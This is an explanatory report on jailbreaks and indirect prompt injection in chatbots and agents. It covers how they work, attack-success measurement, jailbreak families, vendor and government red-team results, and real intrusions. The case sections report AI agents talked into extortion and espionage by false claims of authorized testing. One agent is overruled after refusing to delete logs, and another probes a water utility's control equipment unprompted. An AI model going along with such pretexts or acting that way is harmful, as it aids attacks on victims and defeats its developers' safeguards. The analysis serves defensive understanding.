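# Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection in ChatGPT-Style Systems: Attack, Defense and U.S. Cybersecurity

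## How a deployed chatbot works and where the two attacks enter

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Developers also train these models to refuse certain requests, and companies that build products on them add their own instructions. Two kinds of attack get around this training and these instructions. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, text from an attacker makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those from its user or the company running the product. That text is often in a web page or email that the model reads while working.

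Jailbreaks and prompt injection are both security problems. A jailbroken chatbot may help its user write malicious software, while a chatbot under prompt injection may send a stranger the contents of a mailbox its user asked it to tidy.

### One request, from message to action

Suppose a user asks a ChatGPT-style assistant to find a two-bedroom apartment near a train station and write to the landlord of the best one. The product's software places a system prompt before this request and sends both to the model. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the product and may or may not have developed the model. These instructions cover what the assistant is for, how it should sound and what it must not do.

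The input also includes descriptions of the available tools, which are outside functions the model can call, such as web search or mailbox access. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* states that in its products these descriptions become part of the system message and take up space there like any other text. Earlier turns of the conversation and passages from the user's files may follow. The model reads all of this as one sequence of text, called the context window, before it answers.

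The model then predicts a continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. For the apartment request a useful continuation is a tool call, a short structured message that names the search tool and the terms to search for. The model cannot run the search. OpenAI breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the request and a list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
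3. The application executes the call.
4. The application sends a second request, which now includes the tool's output.
5. The model produces a final reply, or another tool call, in which case the loop goes round again.

By the fourth step, the apartment listings, which strangers wrote, are in the same sequence as the operator's rules and the user's request. When the loop ends, the software displays the reply or sends the email. An agent is a model that takes several steps by itself in this way, using tools such as a browser, mailbox, files or a command line.

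The software labels each piece of text by its source. In the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) specified that the application, not the model, always sets these labels. The labels are ranked by authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which the company's own hard rules come first and neither operators nor users can override them, while many other behaviors are defaults that either may change. Material from files and tools has no such authority. The 2024 text, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes, told models to treat any instructions in that material as information and not follow them.

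The model learned this ranking, however, and nothing outside the model enforces it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that no cryptographic barrier separates instructions from data in the context window, so the model settles conflicts by learned rules of thumb. An operating system can deny a program access to a file, whereas a language model has only a strong tendency to give the system prompt more weight than the apartment listing.

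Safety training and classifiers are two safeguards that work alongside the ranking. In safety training, which follows training on general text, developers reward the model for refusing dangerous requests and answering acceptable ones helpfully. A classifier is a separate model or detector that screens inputs, outputs or the main model's internal activity for signs of attack or misuse, and it can block a reply that the main model would have given. OpenAI presents neither safeguard as complete. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that training can never cover every situation that arises in real use, and that monitoring, policy enforcement and other parts of the product also matter.

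### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the chatbot to break its developer's rules. The user types the attack directly into the chat window from their own account and generally wants the answer for their own purposes. Jailbreaks can work because refusal is a learned behavior that is sensitive to how a request is worded.

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user without access to the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the outsider only needs to place content where the agent will look, such as in web pages, emails, documents, database records or the responses of other software. The model may act on this text because it arrives in the same stream as legitimate instructions.

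OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses an apartment search as its mild example. A listing contains text that causes the assistant to recommend it whatever the user's criteria, and the user ends up with a worse apartment. In the second example, a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, and one message leads the agent to look up the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Both attacks use the same technique, but the second does more damage because the user gave the agent access to a mailbox and permission to send.

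A defender also has to look for different things in the two attacks. A jailbreak is usually an attempt to get content that the developer forbids to everyone, so a classifier can look for that content. A planted instruction may request something ordinary, such as having a mail assistant forward a message, and the problem is then who gave the instruction. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes the attacks by authorization: in a jailbreak the command comes from an authenticated user, someone entitled to give the agent instructions, and in an indirect injection it does not.

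Sources do not always follow these definitions. Many use "direct prompt injection" for cases where users themselves type text that overrides the operator's instructions, for instance to make a company's assistant reveal its system prompt, and some use the term for jailbreaks in general. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, an article by the security vendor Promptfoo, notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software weaknesses, groups the two attacks together in its 2025 list of leading risks.

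Others keep them apart. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves "jailbreak" for requests that are out of bounds in every setting, such as help with a biological weapon. Its example of direct injection is a user who extracts a company's pricing algorithm, which an internal auditor might properly ask to see. An agent that reliably refuses the first kind of request may still comply with the second, so it is reasonable to test for both. But if a jailbreak includes getting a model to do what an operator has configured it to refuse, the pricing case fits either label. A reader who sees "prompt injection" in an incident report therefore has to check whether the user or someone else wrote the offending text.

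An attacker can also combine the two. Suppose the operator of the apartment assistant has told it never to mock other landlords. One landlord hides a passage in a listing that tells the assistant to describe every competing apartment in rude verse, as lines for a comic play. The passage is an indirect injection because it reaches the model through the listing, and the user neither wrote it nor wanted it. The pretext of a play is a jailbreak technique, meant to get the model to break a rule it would otherwise follow. In this example the user only sees rude verse, but the same combination could lead an agent that can run programs to take an action it would have refused if its own user had asked.

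### How the attacks got their names

Prompt injection is slightly older than ChatGPT. On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was asked to translate text containing a contrary order and followed that order instead. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), taking the term from SQL injection, a long-known attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of command language can make the database carry it out. People were building products on GPT-3 the same way, by joining strings of text.

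Within days, users publicly demonstrated the attack on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. They got it to repeat nonsense and threaten the president.

Applications can reliably prevent injection attacks on a database by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in an April 2023 update he judged it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. Role labels have not solved the problem. In 2026 Willison drew attention to research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which found that models still cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from untrusted input.

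The term "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, where it meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several ways users had found past its refusals by the end of that day. People soon began to confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying prompt injection when they meant jailbreaking, and Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, admitted to having long treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

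In all of these early cases, people typed their attacks directly into a model. The indirect form, which the 2026 survey traces to work by Greshake and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, became more important as products began to read web pages and email for their users.

### The U.S. agencies

Several federal bodies publish tests, warnings or rules related to these attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and secures the government's most sensitive systems. The Commerce Department administers most export controls on commercial technology. It also includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance.

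Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cybersecurity capabilities. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, was re-established as CAISI in June 2025. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and that agencies have followed the order unevenly. The center has since changed its name again, and its web page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its earlier publications keep the name CAISI.

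One of those publications, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, uses the term "agent hijacking" for a type of indirect prompt injection in which the planted instructions cause an agent to take harmful actions that its user never asked for. CAISI treats it as the latest form of an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

### What an attack success rate counts

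Most measurements of either attack report an attack success rate. Sometimes this is the share of individual attempts that succeed. More often, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out, it is the share of the attacker's goals that were reached. A goal might be one forbidden request, or one test scenario in which an agent encounters a planted instruction while doing a task. If the tester allows many attempts at each goal and counts the goal as reached when any of them works, the rate rises even though the attack has not improved.

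A model's output is partly random, so the same request can be refused now and answered a minute later. This makes it worthwhile for an attacker to repeat a request. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

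Real attacks vary in their chance of success. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, against five kinds of planted instruction. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had the same 57% chance on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. The 80% average therefore implies that some attacks failed every time while others worked almost at once. The average also combines tasks of different severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them.

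Comparisons between published success rates easily go wrong for this reason. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an older study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The study had sampled 392 responses per request for the first method and counted a request as a success if any one of them worked, but it sampled only one response per request for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also took another study's supposedly harmful requests and gave them unaltered to Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, 50 times each at a setting that makes output more random. Of these requests, 83% got through at least once. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

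The other weak point is the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that translates forbidden requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, on three small open models. The success rate was 96% when any response without a refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% under a stricter judge that assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. In many of the apparent successes, one model had only translated the request back into English.

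Which success rate matters depends on how many times the attacker can try. For someone who can retry freely from an unmonitored account, the relevant figure is the chance of eventually succeeding. If the operator suspends the account after a few suspicious requests, or the agent will process the planted text only once, the success rate per attempt is the better guide.

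## How jailbreaks get past refusals

Safety training uses examples to teach a model to refuse, and the model generalizes from them to new requests rather than following a list of forbidden topics. A jailbreak works when a request falls outside the learned pattern, or when another trained behavior outweighs the tendency to refuse.

### Why a trained refusal can fail

The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023), which attributes the failures of safety training to competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

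Objectives compete because developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text naturally and stay safe. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with a family of jailbreaks they called prefix injection, in which the user asks the model to start its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model writes the phrase because training penalizes it for refusing harmless instructions like this one. A refusal then becomes unlikely because, in ordinary text, people rarely agree to something and then decline it in the next sentence.

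Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can understand and answer a form of request that its refusal training did not include. This can happen because a model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this idea by combining jailbreak techniques that a model blocks when each is used alone, on the hypothesis that safety training did not cover the combination.

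The two causes are still a hypothesis, though *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one. The paper adds that researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

A later finding helps explain why the opening of a reply matters so much. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared versions of two early open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with and without safety training. The training mostly affected the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. It made the models very likely to open with a refusal but did much less to make harmful text unlikely further on. An attacker who got past the opening, for instance by supplying the first words of the reply, could then get harmful text with little difficulty.

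Newer training methods are designed to suppress unsafe replies beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a method that trains in stages with a standard one on three models, measuring how strongly each suppresses the successive tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Total suppression was about three times as large with the staged method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. The staged models were also more resistant to attacks that supply the start of the reply.

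*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model can carry a usable signal of harm while it continues to write harmful text. If a developer interrupts a harmful reply with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model's internal state at that marker clearly indicates that the text is harmful, and the signal is clearer the longer the reply has run. The internal state at the words the model has just produced is much less informative. The paper's method uses the signal at the marker to restore the refusal.

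### The main kinds of jailbreak

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared several kinds of jailbreak on three Anthropic models from 2026, drawing on 7,826 harmful requests. Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, had another language model carry out the attacks through the ordinary developer interface. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful. In one set of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, the panel upheld only 15.5% of the successes that a quicker automatic scorer had flagged.

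| Share of attempts that succeeded | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| Search through a tree of rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

In the last row, a whole search on behalf of one harmful request counts as a single attempt.

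**False pretexts and role-play** exploit competing objectives. A pretext gives the request a respectable purpose, such as teaching or research, so helping seems right. Role-play asks the model to stay in character, which is an ordinary instruction. Ready-made role-play scripts, which Franco included among the fixed templates, now almost never work on the two models tested. But persuasion written for the particular request worked on Fable 5.1 about as often as a full search did, and its success rate reached 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation.

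Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models, so robustness did not improve with every release. The comparison is imperfect because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the others. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, is consistent with this result. It reports that the model underlying both is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify.

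**Disguised wording** exploits mismatched generalization. The user puts the request into a code, a cipher or a little-used language, or breaks the text into fragments for the model to reassemble. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on small open models with translations into Zulu and Scots Gaelic. On the large models in Franco's study, the fixed templates, most of which were disguises of this sort, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 17 of the same number against Fable 5. Developers seem to have largely fixed this weakness for disguises they already know about.

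**Gradual pressure over many turns** probably works through both causes. The user starts with an acceptable request and moves toward the forbidden one in small steps, so each step looks like a continuation of help already given. A model whose safety training consisted mainly of single requests would also have learned little about judging long conversations.

Recent models are better at refusing harmful requests spread across a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because its earlier answers had already assembled part of the campaign. In tests on violent extremism, it also rejected attempts to "start fresh" mid-conversation.

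OpenAI runs a harsher version of this test on its own models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help across a set number of attacks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those OpenAI had used to train it.

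**Splitting a task** goes further than gradual pressure because no single request has to be objectionable. OpenAI warns that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. This is again a weakness of coverage, though in a looser sense, because the model has learned to judge the requests it sees, while the harm comes from combining them.

Anthropic tested jailbreaks with an automated attacker built on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards. The attacker broke short cyber tasks into smaller pieces, could take up to 400 turns, and could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks using the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% using Opus 4.8, and 5% using Fable 5. All three targets had their usual classifiers switched on, so the fall to 5% reflects the whole product and is only weak evidence of how much the model's own refusals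 contributed.

**Automated search** looks for gaps of either kind rather than exploiting a separate weakness. A program tries a wording, reads the reply and revises the wording until it finds a gap. In Franco's study, most successful searches needed only one or two revisions. The models' results were closer when Franco counted only the attempts that drew an answer. The tree search then succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 in the table came from replying less often. Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 replied to 91%.

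Attackers can also look for jailbreaks on one model and try them on another. How well the jailbreaks transfer depends on how much the models differ. 0DIN, which keeps a catalog of known jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure would probably have been higher if Anthropic had not suspended access during the test. Old jailbreaks become much less useful when a new model appears, but attackers who search again can find new ones.

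### Why cyber requests are the hardest case

A security tester hired by a company to break into its network needs the same technical help as a criminal trying to break in. Requests for this help are dual-use, meaning that they serve both defenders and attackers. Many people are paid to find and exploit software flaws, whereas few have a good reason to ask how to make a nerve agent.

In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It prohibits some, such as writing ransomware, because they help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (authorized break-ins to test a system) and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Low-risk dual use includes scanning systems that are already open to the public. Benign work includes debugging and repairing known flaws. Anthropic writes that whether high-risk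 work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization.

A model usually cannot check whether a user is authorized to do what they describe. A user can claim that a client has approved a security test even if there is no client. The facts that would settle the matter, such as who owns the server or whether anyone signed a contract, are outside the context window, and a forged document can look just like a real one. More refusal training can make the model stricter with both honest and dishonest users, but it cannot help the model tell them apart if their messages are identical.

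For this reason, companies also rely on decisions made outside the conversation. Anthropic chose to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 for everyone until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk, and both companies give vetted defenders more permissive access. Each of these measures puts someone at a disadvantage, usually defenders who have not been vetted.

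OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives margins of error of roughly three percentage points for Astra and five for Sol, so chance does not explain the gap.

The test's design exaggerates the gap between Astra and the older models, however. Attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI cautions that those models' low scores do not represent their behavior in ordinary use. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra's high score is some evidence that it also resists attacks it did not train on.

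Astra did better on the other subjects in the same set, refusing between 94.7% and 98.3% of prompts about biological threats and violence. This only weakly supports the idea that cyber requests are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite pattern, refusing 59% of cyber prompts but as few as 5.8% in one of the biological sets, so the scores also depend on which prompts the attackers produced. Astra's result also doesn't hold for the whole family, since GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month, refused 79.8% of the cyber prompts.

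All of these tests use a fixed set of prompts and leave out the classifiers that screen the deployed product. The 91.5% result means that roughly one in twelve cyber jailbreaks in the test still worked on Astra without those classifiers.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A refusal rate counts every successful prompt equally, although some give an attacker much more than others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a probably harmless request that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors, so the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each request.

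A jailbreak's breadth matters particularly in cyberattacks, which take many steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak may get help finding a flaw but then meet a refusal when asking how to exploit it. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker can get help with the later steps too.

Anthropic has proposed rating the severity of a jailbreak from 0 to 4, based on its breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could obtain the technique. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have rated as severe, but the same output today would rate 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

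The scale is a draft, and people still disagree over what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers found a bypass that led to the model's suspension in June 2026, and Anthropic classes it as minor. Companies have a stake in these judgments, so tests by outsiders are more valuable.

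The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested both companies' cyber safeguards. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew out forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, the jailbreak took six hours to develop, and a configuration problem then kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix.

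Fable 5 resisted better in some respects. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. In about two more days, they extended it to tasks with several steps, and the model sometimes carried out a number of malicious actions in a row. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably. These results were interim, and the institute warned against ranking Fable 5 against other models by how long the jailbreaks took, since the testers had to adapt their methods along the way.

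Other outsiders had less success, though many of them worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A public bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they report, drew about 100,000 attempts on that version by June 5, 2026. It produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. Participants could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. A company called Trajectory Labs used custom software and repeated attempts to get the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It needed five days just to adapt a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards.

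OpenAI had four private firms try to jailbreak Astra and gave them more information than an ordinary user has, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Some jailbreaks make a model's work worse, so a jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden behavior and left the model capable enough to do the task. None of the firms found one that counted. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and is still testing the protections against new variations.

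## Attackers who used jailbroken chatbots

Criminals and state-backed hackers used jailbroken chatbots in real intrusions in 2025 and 2026. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that run the models. These companies can read an attacker's conversations with the model but usually see little of what happens on the victim's network. In the best-documented cases, the attackers pretended to be security testers with permission to break in, a claim the model had no way to check.

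### Two campaigns run through Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can write programs, run commands and read the results on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used it for data theft and extortion against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and a defense contractor. Anthropic did not name the criminal or the victims. Some of the victims were probably American, because the stolen files included Social Security numbers and documents covered by ITAR, the U.S. export rules for military technology.

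The criminal got past refusals by claiming that the work was authorized security testing, in a file that Claude Code loaded in every session. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the networks it entered, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It also sorted the stolen data and studied the victims' finances to work out how much each might pay. It wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin and threatening to publish the data.

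Anthropic records few failures in this case. Claude's first attempts to hide one program from Windows' built-in antivirus software failed, and it suggested others. Anthropic does not explain how it noticed the operation or whether anyone paid. It banned the accounts and then began building a classifier for this kind of activity, which suggests that its existing classifiers were poorly suited to catching it.

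The second campaign was espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and did not say whether any were in the United States.

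The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms. They built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to separate instances of Claude, so that no instance received the whole plan. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote the code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

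Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it did not publish the calculation. The figure describes the division of labor and doesn't measure how much worse the group would have done without Claude.

Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so its operators had to check all its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company's detection systems eventually flagged the sustained activity, and over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them and notified victims.

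### The breach of Mexican government bodies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into Mexican government networks. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the Israeli startup Gambit Security found the attack while looking for traces that hackers left in public view. Those traces included long conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts.

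The security vendor SOCRadar summarized Gambit's later technical report in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which lists nine victims, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments and a water utility. The attacker took 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million records from Mexico City's civil registry. Both figures exceed Mexico's population, so they count database entries, not people.

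The attacker told Claude that the work was part of a bug bounty. Claude balked when the instructions included deleting logs, replying that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker then stopped arguing and gave it a detailed set of standing instructions, and Claude complied. SOCRadar reports that about 40 minutes passed between the first refusal and running commands on a tax authority server. Anthropic says Claude continued to refuse some requests during the campaign.

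The attacker used the two companies' models for different tasks. Claude helped with the break-ins and generated about three-quarters of the commands run on remote machines. The attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. A separate program sent data from 305 of the tax authority's servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports on what each machine held and how to use it.

OpenAI's response is hard to reconcile with that account. According to Claims Journal, the company said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused. The model may still have answered requests to summarize a server's settings, because administrators ask for the same thing. In that case, the attacker would not have needed a jailbreak for this part.

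Two of the supposed victims also disputed Gambit's findings. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the same day as its first findings, so it had a commercial reason to want attention.

A second company, Dragos, which specializes in the security of industrial systems, examined the evidence for one victim, the water utility serving Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that the models had written. Dragos confirmed a serious compromise of the utility's office network. While exploring that network, Claude found a server connected to the equipment that runs the water system. The attacker had shown no interest in such equipment, but Claude identified it as important and looked for a way in.

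In that attempt, Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial equipment. SOCRadar attributes the failure to the utility's up-to-date software and careful handling of passwords.

### Trim's path from tutorial to product

The attacker in the Mexican case used a jailbreak for their own campaign, but a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim tried to sell the results of jailbreaking to others. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports research by the security company Cato Networks, which followed Trim's posts on a Russian-language crime forum. Trim began in March 2026 with a tutorial on six ways to get around Claude Opus's refusals, and by June 21 he was advertising a finished product.

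The tutorial relied on false professional identities and on rewording requests that Claude had refused. Trim said that one method worked 90% of the time, but this is a seller's claim that no published test supports. He also recommended other models for requests that Claude kept refusing. According to Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, Trim also suggested renting a powerful server to run a model locally, which would remove the provider's restrictions altogether.

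Trim's product checked websites for flaws. It combined Claude Opus 4.8, which assessed the most serious findings, with GLM-5, a Chinese model that explained how to exploit them. It also ran 14 conventional scanning tools, many of which security testers already use. Trim promised a report on any website in under ten minutes and offered free access to the first 50 testers.

Neither account identifies a victim or shows how much the two models improved on the scanners alone. The case is better evidence of how cheaply someone can package a jailbreak. Trim said he had paid a reseller $4 for the API key, a code that lets a program use Claude at the key owner's expense.

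### Campaigns in the latest reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, and credits this partly to their stronger safeguards. The report focuses on what the attackers achieved and gives little detail on how they got past refusals, so Claude might have answered some of their requests without a jailbreak.

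A Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and also targeted people connected to U.S. foreign policy. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation. The group stole email from at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system.

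The group also used AI agents to monitor whether antivirus products detected its malicious programs. When a program was detected, the agents changed and rebuilt it until it no longer was. Defenders have long relied on each new detection to slow attackers down. Anthropic argues that a capable group can now, "at least in theory", recover faster than defenders can respond. It gives no figures for how long the rebuilt programs went undetected.

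Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, worked on a larger scale. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

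In Changsha, China, a group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. The group found several in one major product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Automated searches of network devices produced more than a dozen other possible flaws in one month. The group targeted about 50 organizations. A separate set of agents collected public material from U.S. military and government websites on a schedule.

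A single French-speaking activist ran the campaign with the fewest resources, attacking political parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets, used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and then built a search engine to look up supporters of a political movement by name in stolen data.

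OpenAI's published cases are generally less dramatic. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes people, apparently tied to Russian-speaking criminal groups, who used ChatGPT to refine programs for stealing passwords and controlling victims' computers. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) covers users whose interests matched those of Chinese intelligence. They sought help writing phishing emails and short scripts, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and U.S. organizations.

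More recent OpenAI reports focus less on hacking. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes fake social media accounts whose posts mostly attracted little or no attention. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported bans on a Cambodian operation that ran romance and investment scams. Both cases involve misuse of a chatbot, but neither shows that anyone used a jailbreak to break into a computer.

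### Stolen keys and resold access

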